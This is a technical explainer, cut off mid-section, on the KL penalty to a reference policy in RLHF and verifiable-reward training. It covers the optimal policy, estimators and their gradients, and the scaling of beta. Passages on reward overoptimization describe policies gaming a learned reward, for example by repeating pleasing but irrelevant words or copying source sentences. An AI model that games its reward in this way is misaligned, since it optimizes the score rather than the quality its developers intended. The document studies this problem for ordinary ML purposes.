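# The KL penalty to a reference policy as a way to keep a language model's skills during RLHF

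## What the KL penalty is and what it is meant to protect

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. A second model scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 also subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the model moves away from a frozen copy of the model that training started from. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

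Practitioners hope the penalty will, among other things, preserve a model's skills. A model that could translate French or answer questions about a passage before RLHF should still be able to afterwards, even if few of the training prompts involve either. Researchers disagree about how well the penalty achieves this, partly because the people who introduced it mostly meant it to solve other problems.

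### The training pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and generates a response by sampling one token after another. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "policy" for the resulting probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a large body of internet text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the three steps that usually follow, which they used to turn GPT-3, then OpenAI's pretrained model, into InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), about 40 hired labelers wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to reproduce them. In the second, the labelers ranked between four and nine sampled responses to the same prompt. The team used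 these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The difference between the numbers for two responses estimates the log-odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. In the third step, the SFT model sampled responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the SFT model's weights to raise the score.

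The KL penalty belongs to the third step. It measures the policy's distance from a reference policy, which for InstructGPT was a frozen copy of the SFT model, though Lambert notes that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve. The choice of reference affects which skills the penalty can preserve. If SFT has already damaged a skill, the reference has that damage too, and a policy that stays close to it will keep the damage.

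Forgetting here means getting worse at tasks the model could do before the training stage in question. Ouyang and colleagues observed it on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a text) and French-to-English translation. They called it an example of an "alignment tax", a loss of capability that comes with training a model to do what its users want. They compared the model with GPT-3, so the tax they report includes any loss during SFT.

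### Two directions of KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over responses, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average, over samples from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. It is asymmetric, so it is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

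KL divergence is asymmetric, so there are two ways to compare a policy π with its reference. Reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref), is an average over the policy's samples. It becomes large when the policy often produces responses that the reference would almost never produce. Responses that the policy has stopped producing add almost nothing, because each response is weighted by its probability under the policy. Forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), is an average over the reference's samples, so it becomes large when the policy has stopped producing responses that the reference often gives.

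The standard penalty in RLHF is reverse KL. It is convenient because the training loop already samples from the policy and only has to score those samples under both the policy and the reference model. Several estimators can turn these scores into a KL value. However, reverse KL is less sensitive than forward KL when the policy stops producing responses that the reference model would give.

### The objective and its optimum

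With prompts x from a training set D and a reward r(x, y) for response y, RLHF looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy.

This problem has an exact solution if π may be any distribution at all. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and many other works derive it as follows. For a single prompt, both terms are averages over the policy's samples, so they combine into one:

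$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum Z(x) repairs this and defines a new policy:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

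Substituting π* turns the objective for that prompt into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to π*. This divergence differs from the penalty, which is KL to the reference, because π* is the reference reweighted by reward.

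Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove that the equivalence also holds for restricted families of policies, such as the distributions that a particular neural network can represent. The best policy in such a family is the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

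Under this formula, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between any two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. Suppose labelers prefer one response to another by three to one and the reward model captures this accurately. At β = 1, the odds in favor of the preferred response triple. At β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of three to the tenth power, about 59,000. Two responses with equal reward keep their reference odds at any β.

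An example with three responses shows how this affects a whole distribution. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A and C.

| | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.6 | 0.396 | 0.00009 |
| Probability of B | 0.3 | 0.538 | 0.9999 |
| Probability of C | 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.00002 |
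| Reverse KL, in nats | 0 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Forward KL, in nats | 0 | 0.12 | 5.80 |

At β = 1, Z is 0.6 + 0.3e + 0.1, or about 1.52, so the probability of B is 0.82/1.52, or about 0.54. The policy favors B but still answers A about 40% of the time. Always answering B would earn the full reward of 1, but the KL divergence would be 1.20 nats, for a net score of −0.20. That is worse than the 0.3 the policy would score if it never changed. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the same divergence is only 0.12, and the best policy answers B almost every time.

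A and C stay in their old ratio of six to one throughout, but at β = 0.1 the policy gives A, once its most common answer, only about once in 11,000 samples. Reverse KL hardly reflects this change. B was fairly likely to begin with, so reverse KL cannot exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.204 nats, however small β becomes. Forward KL keeps growing as A and C vanish. The change does no harm if A and C were worthless, but if they were good answers that the reward happened not to credit, the policy has almost completely lost them despite a modest-looking reverse KL. How often real models lose rare behaviours this way is a separate empirical question.

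Real training also stops short of the optimum. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, checked this with a 124-million-parameter model and a known reward, a classifier's rating of how positive a text was. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many samples from the starting model and reweighting them by exp(r/β), then compared it with the reward PPO reached at the same KL. A significant gap remained after two million training samples, and longer training largely closed it. The formula therefore describes the optimal policy, which a given run may not reach.

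### Three purposes

The oldest purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the output well formed. The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a prior behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to recurrent neural networks that generated melodies and, in a second experiment, text codes for drug-like molecules. They trained a network on existing melodies, froze a copy, and then used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that obeyed rules of music theory, with a penalty for diverging from the frozen copy. Such rules capture only a small part of what makes a tune pleasant. The network had to learn the rest from the data, and in earlier methods reinforcement learning could overwrite what it had learned.

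Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to language models trained on human preferences, using the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one task, labelers picked the most positive continuation of a passage from a book. The labelers judged style, and the researchers relied on the KL term for "coherence and topicality", so the penalty helped define the task in that experiment.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain why a penalty like this is needed. Without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among several that tie. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and a model that gives the one best text every time is still a poor language model. They cite loss of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation as signs that this collapse occurs in practice.

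The penalty is also meant to protect against reward overoptimization, which is a problem with the reward itself. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that an earlier policy produced. As the new policy moves away from that one, its responses become unlike any in the comparisons, and the scores become less reliable. The learned reward can then keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) mentions policies that raise their scores by repeating pleasing but irrelevant words. Ziegler and colleagues listed this kind of protection among their reasons for the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues gave it as their reason for adding the penalty to InstructGPT.

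The third purpose, retaining skills, is discussed much less in the early papers. Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve "information learned from data", but they meant information about melodies, in a network that only wrote melodies. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues present KL control as an answer to "catastrophic forgetting". Their example is a model that, when trained against toxicity, ends up producing one nonsensical but harmless sequence. This model has forgotten the original distribution on the same task it is being trained on, which is close to the collapse described above. The kind of forgetting that matters for the alignment tax is different: a model may still write polite, varied and fluent answers but translate French worse than before.

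Evidence that the KL penalty works for one purpose does not show that it works for another. InstructGPT is the clearest case. Labelers strongly preferred its outputs to GPT-3's, with or without additions to the KL penalty, but the benchmark losses appeared despite the penalty. To reduce them, Ouyang and colleagues added a separately weighted term for next-token training on pretraining text. This does not settle whether a heavier KL penalty could have done the same. Ziegler and colleagues had the reverse problem with summarization. Their policies, also trained with a KL penalty, wrote readable and mostly accurate summaries by copying whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on the other. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality the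 researchers wanted, perhaps because copying is quick to check, a problem that keeping the policy close to a fluent model did not correct.

The second and third purposes overlap if Xiong and colleagues are right that the alignment tax comes mainly from policies exploiting flaws in the reward model, since a penalty that stops the exploitation should then also preserve skills. But a policy can also lose skills without any flaw in the reward, because all its skills share the same weights. An update that improves answers to customer requests can also change how the policy translates. The objective averages KL over only the training prompts, so it would not penalize a shift on translation prompts unless the training set contained some.

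### How the penalty differs from PPO's clipping

PPO has its own limit on how far the policy moves, which can easily be confused with the KL penalty. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples without letting the policy change too much at once. For each action (each token, in a language model), PPO divides its probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that generated the batch. Once that ratio leaves a narrow interval, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves the objective.

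After each batch, PPO resets the clipping interval around the current model's probabilities, so the model from the start of training plays no part in the calculation. A token's probability can rise by a factor of 1.2 in each of thirteen successive rounds, staying within the limit every time, and end up more than ten times as high. An RLHF run with PPO normally uses both clipping, which restrains the size of each update, and a KL penalty, which grows with the total distance from the reference.

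The same paper adds to the confusion by testing a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping. That penalty also measures divergence from the weights that generated the current batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, its best setting scored 0.74 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.82 for clipping. Those policies began as random networks and had no earlier skills to lose, so the comparison is evidence about stable training but not about forgetting.

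### Verifiable rewards, and why their results need care

Much of the recent evidence on forgetting comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method closely related to RLHF. In RLVR, a program checks each response and supplies the reward, for instance by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes RLVR as the same training loop with a different source of reward. The optimum derived above also holds for RLVR whenever the KL term is present.

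Many RLVR recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty, setting β to zero to speed up learning. Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models are. That removes most of the penalty's second purpose, which is to limit overoptimization. If a model keeps its old skills through RLVR without the penalty, that is evidence about retention, but it does not show that RLHF could safely drop the penalty. In RLHF, the model could still exploit errors in the reward model, and this might do damage of its own.

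RLVR and RLHF also differ in the form of their rewards. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds from the reference policy at the optimum. A checker typically gives every correct answer the same score, so the RLVR objective favors moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones without changing the relative odds among the correct ones. A reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, and a small β magnifies those differences, so the RLHF objective favors rearranging the entire distribution.

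RLVR and RLHF also differ in their prompts and starting points. Well over half of the InstructGPT prompts that labelers sorted by use were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, which have no answer that a program could check. Some RLVR runs also start directly from a pretrained model, so the reference is that model rather than one that has been through SFT. Findings about how training on a model's own samples changes its distribution have a fair chance of carrying over from RLVR to RLHF, but findings about how strong a penalty a run needs, or whether it needs one, are much less likely to.

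## How the penalty is computed, per token and per response

The RLHF objective weighs the reward against the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference policy's distributions over whole responses. Computing this divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible beyond a few tokens, so training code estimates it from responses the policy has just sampled. There are several ways to do this, and they do not all penalize the same quantity.

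### From tokens to whole responses

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. Write $s_t$ for the prompt together with the tokens before position t. The log-ratio of a whole response is then a sum over positions:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|s_t)}.$$

Now average both sides over responses sampled from the policy. The left side becomes the KL divergence between whole responses, or sequence-level KL. On the right, averaging over the next token while holding $s_t$ fixed gives the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position, or per-token KL. The result is the chain rule for KL divergence:

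$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{seq}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Sequence-level KL grows with length because it is a sum over tokens. If the two models differ by 0.02 nats at every position, the total is 4 nats for a 200-token answer and 40 nats for a 2,000-token answer. At a fixed β, the longer answer's penalty is therefore ten times as large, even though the drift per token is the same.

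The optimal policy's reward minus its KL penalty can't be lower than the reference policy's, so β times its KL can't exceed the reward it has gained. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.05, its sequence-level KL is at most 20 nats, whatever the length. That allows an average of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens but only 0.01 over 2,000. A penalty on whole responses therefore keeps the policy much closer to the reference per token in a long chain of reasoning than in a short reply.

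### Where PPO puts the penalty

The reward model gives one score for a finished response, while the log-ratio is available at every token. The standard PPO arrangement charges the log-ratio token by token and adds the score at the last one:

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|s_t)}+\mathbb{1}[t=T]\;r(x,y).$$

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes the penalty as turning a single number into a vector with one entry per token. For example, with a β of 0.1, a four-token response with log-ratios of 0.1, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.05 and a score of 1.2 gets rewards of −0.01, 0.005, −0.03 and 1.195. These add up to 1.16, which is the score minus β times the log-ratio of the whole response.

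PPO then credits each token with the total reward from its position onward, usually using a second network that predicts this total. The first token in the example gets 1.16 and the third gets 1.165. An early token's total therefore includes the penalties on later tokens as well as its own.

### What averaging by length changes

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the KL estimate out of the reward and puts it in the loss as a separate term at each token. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and computes an "advantage" for each response, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the GRPO objective with each response's total also divided by its number of tokens.

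Averaging the KL over a response's tokens removes the effect of length from the reported value. A drift of 0.02 nats per token is reported as 0.02 whether the response has 200 tokens or 2,000. If a run averages the KL but doesn't divide the reward by length, the longer response can drift ten times as far in total for the same penalty.

GRPO divides both the reward term and the KL penalty by the response's length, so the balance between them within a response stays the same. However, each token in a 2,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as a token in a 200-token answer.

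### Three estimators

At each position, the exact per-token KL is a sum over the whole vocabulary, which for current models typically runs to between 130,000 and 260,000 tokens. Storing both models' probabilities for all of them at every position takes a great deal of memory, so most code uses only the token that the policy actually sampled. In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman proposed three estimators of this kind. With u for the reference policy's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's,

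$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u.$$

For a token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference, u is 0.5 and the three estimates are 0.693, 0.240 and 0.193. They differ a lot on a single token but much less on average. Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
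| Policy's probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Reference's probability | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.173 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.180 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.173 |

The exact reverse KL is 0.173. k1 and k3 average to this value, and k2's average is slightly off. k1 is noisy because it is negative whenever the policy samples a token to which it assigns lower probability than the reference does. Its standard deviation here is 0.57, compared with 0.11 for k3, which is never negative. k3 is unbiased because u averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples, so adding u − 1 to k1 reduces the noise without changing the mean.

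Some implementations, including the one in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, instead clamp negative estimates to zero for stability. Clamping k1 in this example would double its average to 0.347.

k3 looks like the best of the three, and this is the usual reason for choosing it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, object that the low variance depends on the two models being close, and that a good estimate of the KL's value need not give a good training signal.

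### The gradients

Training uses the gradient of the estimate. The average of an estimator k depends on the model's weights in two ways: they affect k itself, and they affect which tokens the policy samples. The product rule separates the two:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

Putting k in either the loss or the reward generally gives only part of the gradient. If k is in the loss, automatic differentiation produces only the first term because it can't differentiate through sampling. If k is in the reward, policy-gradient methods produce only the second term because they treat the reward as a constant.

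The derivations below also use the fact that the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero. This average equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1.

For k1, the gradient inside the first term is just ∇log π, so that term averages to zero. The second term is then the whole gradient of reverse KL:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

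Putting k1 in the reward, as in the PPO setup, gives the right gradient for the objective. If k1 is in the loss instead, it gives no penalty on average, whatever the value of β, because the reference policy drops out of the derivative and only noise remains.

Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, the same expression as in the equation above. k2 therefore has the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though it is the only one of the estimators whose value is biased. Liu and colleagues recommend it for this reason. They present its equivalence with k1 in the reward as new, but Tang and Munos (2025) had derived the k2 gradient a few months earlier in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

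Differentiating k3 gives (1 − u)∇log π. The 1 averages to zero. Multiplying by u turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k_3]=-\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so the KL it reports is an estimate of reverse KL, but its updates descend the gradient of forward KL at each token. Tang and Munos call this effect "completely incidental" because it comes entirely from the u − 1 term, which Schulman added in his post only to reduce noise.

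Both directions of KL are zero only when the policy equals the reference, so the difference matters once there is a reward to trade against. Tang and Munos give the optimum under a forward-KL penalty as

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In their small tabular experiments, a policy trained with k3 in the loss converged to this optimum and not to the reverse-KL one. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the reverse-KL optimum at β = 0.1 almost never gives A, the reference's most common response. The forward-KL optimum at the same β gives A about 5.8% of the time.

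The two updates also differ in size when the policy is far from the reference. The weight on ∇log π is log(π/π_ref) for reverse KL and 1 − u for k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues point out that these weights nearly agree when the models are close but diverge quickly as the models move apart. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.0005, the weights are 6.9 and 0.999, so k3 corrects the policy much less. If the probabilities are swapped, the weights are −6.9 and −999. The policy rarely samples such a token, but when it does, k3 produces a very large update.

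k3 in the reward is worse. Its gradient works out to that of reverse KL minus that of forward KL, so the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference in one sense while pushing it away in another. Near the reference, the two almost cancel. Further out, forward KL can grow without limit while reverse KL stays modest, so the "penalty" can reward the policy for abandoning tokens that the reference uses.

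All of this assumes that the samples come from the current policy. In practice, the policy has often changed by a few gradient steps since it generated the batch, and each term then needs reweighting by the ratio of new to old probabilities. PPO applies this correction automatically when the penalty is in the reward, but Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss usually omit it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the weighting that each variant needs.

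### What a per-token loss leaves out

Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, and on that assumption k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward exactly. Most code applies the estimator to each token separately, which gives something else. Writing $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the policy's to the reference's probability of token t, the full gradient of sequence-level KL and the gradient from a per-token k2 loss are

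$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{j\ge t}\log\rho_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t|s_t)\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log\rho_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t|s_t)\Big].$$

The per-token loss drops every term with j > t. These terms account for a token's effect on later text.

For example, suppose a response can open in two ways, and the policy gives each opening the same probability as the reference does. After the first opening, their predictions stay identical. After the second, they differ by 0.02 nats at each of the next 200 tokens. A per-token loss doesn't affect the choice of opening, because the log-ratio there is zero. The full gradient includes the later penalty of about 4 nats for the second opening, so the policy learns to avoid it.

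The mismatch is greater with k3, because a true forward KL between whole responses requires preceding text sampled from the reference, and GRPO samples it from the policy. Tang and Munos conclude that a per-token k3 loss does not give even part of the gradient of any sequence-level divergence. The loss can restore a next token's lost probability only in contexts that the policy still reaches.

Researchers disagree about whether the missing terms are worth including. Yao and colleagues add them back to GRPO. For each token, they sum the log-ratios from that position to the end, multiply by β and subtract the result from the advantage, which takes about ten lines of code. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, the 30-billion-parameter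 model scored 63.9% with their version, 51.3% with the usual per-token loss and 53.1% with no penalty. The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on the same problems with the per-token loss (46.5%) than with their version (41.1%).

In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) argue that the full gradient doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. Their main evidence is a test in which a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6% over seven datasets, while ordinary GRPO reached 31.2%. WARP also measures KL from a moving reference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing terms.

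### *A Comedy of Estimators*

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compare these choices most directly in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, using verifiable rewards rather than a learned reward model. They tried k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For the policy gradient, they took each response's reward and subtracted the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, without dividing by a standard deviation.

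| Estimator and placement | Average gradient at one token | Training in the runs of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

The results match the algebra closely. With k1 in the loss, the Llama runs were unstable at every β except 0.1. The Qwen runs that stayed stable performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as expected if the penalty averages to zero.

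Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. k1 in the reward performed better for both models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on the science questions. For Llama, it was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science.

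The researchers credit the unbiased gradient, and a further experiment supports this explanation. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, which restores the correct gradient even for k3. With k3 in both places at β = 0.1, Qwen did better than with k3 in the loss alone and had the best science scores of any arrangement tested.

The runs were matched on β but not on how far the policy moved. Higher β lowered the scores for both stable arrangements, and k3 in the loss kept forward KL from the starting model lower than k1 in the reward did. Part of k1's advantage may therefore come from a looser constraint, though Shah and colleagues say their measurements of forward KL and entropy do not explain the gap.

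The science questions are also weak evidence about forgetting. If training had been eroding the models' science knowledge, a heavier penalty should have protected it, but a heavier penalty lowered those scores too. More likely, mathematics training improved the answers to science questions and the penalty reduced that improvement. None of the tests covered a skill as far from the training task as translation.

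In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained on samples generated by weights several updates old, a common way to speed up large runs. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct was unstable without a penalty, and adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized it. When the same model was trained on fresh samples to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, it did best with no penalty.

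The arrangement Yao and colleagues prefer, with k1 in the reward, does not work with every algorithm. When they used it with GRPO, training collapsed for all three of their models. They attribute this to the way GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. When every response in a group is correct, the verifiable rewards are equal and the group should contribute nothing. But with the penalty in the reward, the rewards still differ, and only because of KL. Dividing these differences by their standard deviation scales them up to the size of an ordinary advantage, and β cancels out.

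### Corrected and top-k estimators

To get both the value and the gradient right, Zhang and Ba (2026) multiply a per-token estimator by the policy's probability of the sampled token divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This factor equals 1, so it leaves the value unchanged, but its gradient is ∇log π, which supplies the term that automatic differentiation leaves out. For k3, the weight on ∇log π becomes k3 + (1 − u), which simplifies to −log u, the correct weight for reverse KL. The correction applies to each token separately, so the gradient still omits each token's effect on later tokens.

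They also propose computing the KL exactly over the k most likely tokens and estimating the rest from one extra sampled token. This uses far more information than a single token, with a small fraction of the memory needed for the full vocabulary. It works because next-token probability is concentrated on a few tokens. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, finds that the larger model's top 16 tokens hold most of the probability.

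A simpler version treats all the remaining tokens as one symbol. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this never overestimates the KL. The shortfall equals the probability of the lumped tokens times the divergence among them. When the top 100 tokens are kept, that probability is at most about 1%. The estimate includes changes in the total probability of the lumped tokens, but not changes in how that probability is divided among them.

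In Zhang and Ba's search-engine experiments, GRPO with a reference that slowly follows the policy averaged 34.8% with the usual k3 loss, 36.4% with top-k reverse KL and 42.3% with top-k forward KL. Adding a term that moves probability from the top tokens to the rest raised the reverse KL average to 42.5%. With k at 32, forward KL still scored 42.2% without the estimate for the unlikely tokens.

These gains are on the kind of task the model was being trained on, and because the reference moves, the penalty no longer measures distance from the starting model. The gains show that a less noisy penalty can help a model learn, but they provide little evidence about whether it keeps old skills.

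### The same β can mean different penalties

Suppose two runs use a β of 0.05, and in each the policy has drifted by 0.02 nats at every token of a 2,000-token response. With k1 in the reward, the penalty on the first token includes the divergence at every later token, so it is 0.05 × 40, or 2, which is twice the usual reward for a correct answer. With k3 in a per-token loss, the penalty's weight on the same token is 0.05 × (1 − e^(−0.02)), or about 0.001. Subtracting the average over other responses removes whatever part of the 2 they share, so the practical gap is smaller, but the k1 penalty still depends on the rest of the response, while the k3 weight depends only on the drift at that token.

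A paper that reports only β therefore leaves the strength of its penalty largely unknown. To compare two runs, readers also need to know which estimator each run used, whether it applied the estimator in the reward or the loss, how it handled length, and which reference policy it used. The measured KL is a better guide than β if both runs report it in the same direction and on the same basis, either per token or per response.

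## How the strength of the penalty is chosen

The right value of β depends on the size of the rewards, the estimator, and the length of the responses. Some developers set a target for the KL and use a rule that adjusts β during training. Most now use a small fixed β, which they pick by comparing finished runs.

### The scale of the reward

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves β alone. The objective becomes

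$$10\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=10\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{10}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by ten. Factoring ten out of the objective leaves the original rewards with a penalty coefficient of β/10, and the factor itself does not affect which policy is best. The formula for the optimal policy gives the same result because it contains the reward and β only as the ratio r/β. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy, since the constant cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

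The factor of ten also multiplies the gradient, but this matters little in practice because the Adam optimizers common in RLHF rescale each step by the recent size of the gradient. The equivalence fails if part of the reward has a fixed size. For example, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of two ways to train on preferences, sets the reward to a large negative number such as −10 when a response is cut off. That number would also have to be multiplied by ten for the equivalence to hold.

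Reward models do not share a scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their model's log-odds scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's own samples. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 2, a β of 0.1 after rescaling would equal a β of 0.2 before it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts, only shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

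GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation σ of the rewards in its group, so multiplying all the rewards by ten has no effect. Dividing by σ changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying β by σ, so the effective coefficient varies between prompts in the same run. With right-or-wrong rewards, σ is √(p(1−p)), where p is the fraction of correct answers. The effective coefficient is therefore 0.5β on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 0.1β on one that it solves 99% of the time.

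### Two rules for adjusting β

Schulman and colleagues included an adaptive penalty in the original PPO paper because they found it hard to choose one β for different problems, or even for a single problem as the policy changes. Their rule sets a target for the KL between the policies before and after an update. After each update it measures that KL, d, and changes β for the next one:

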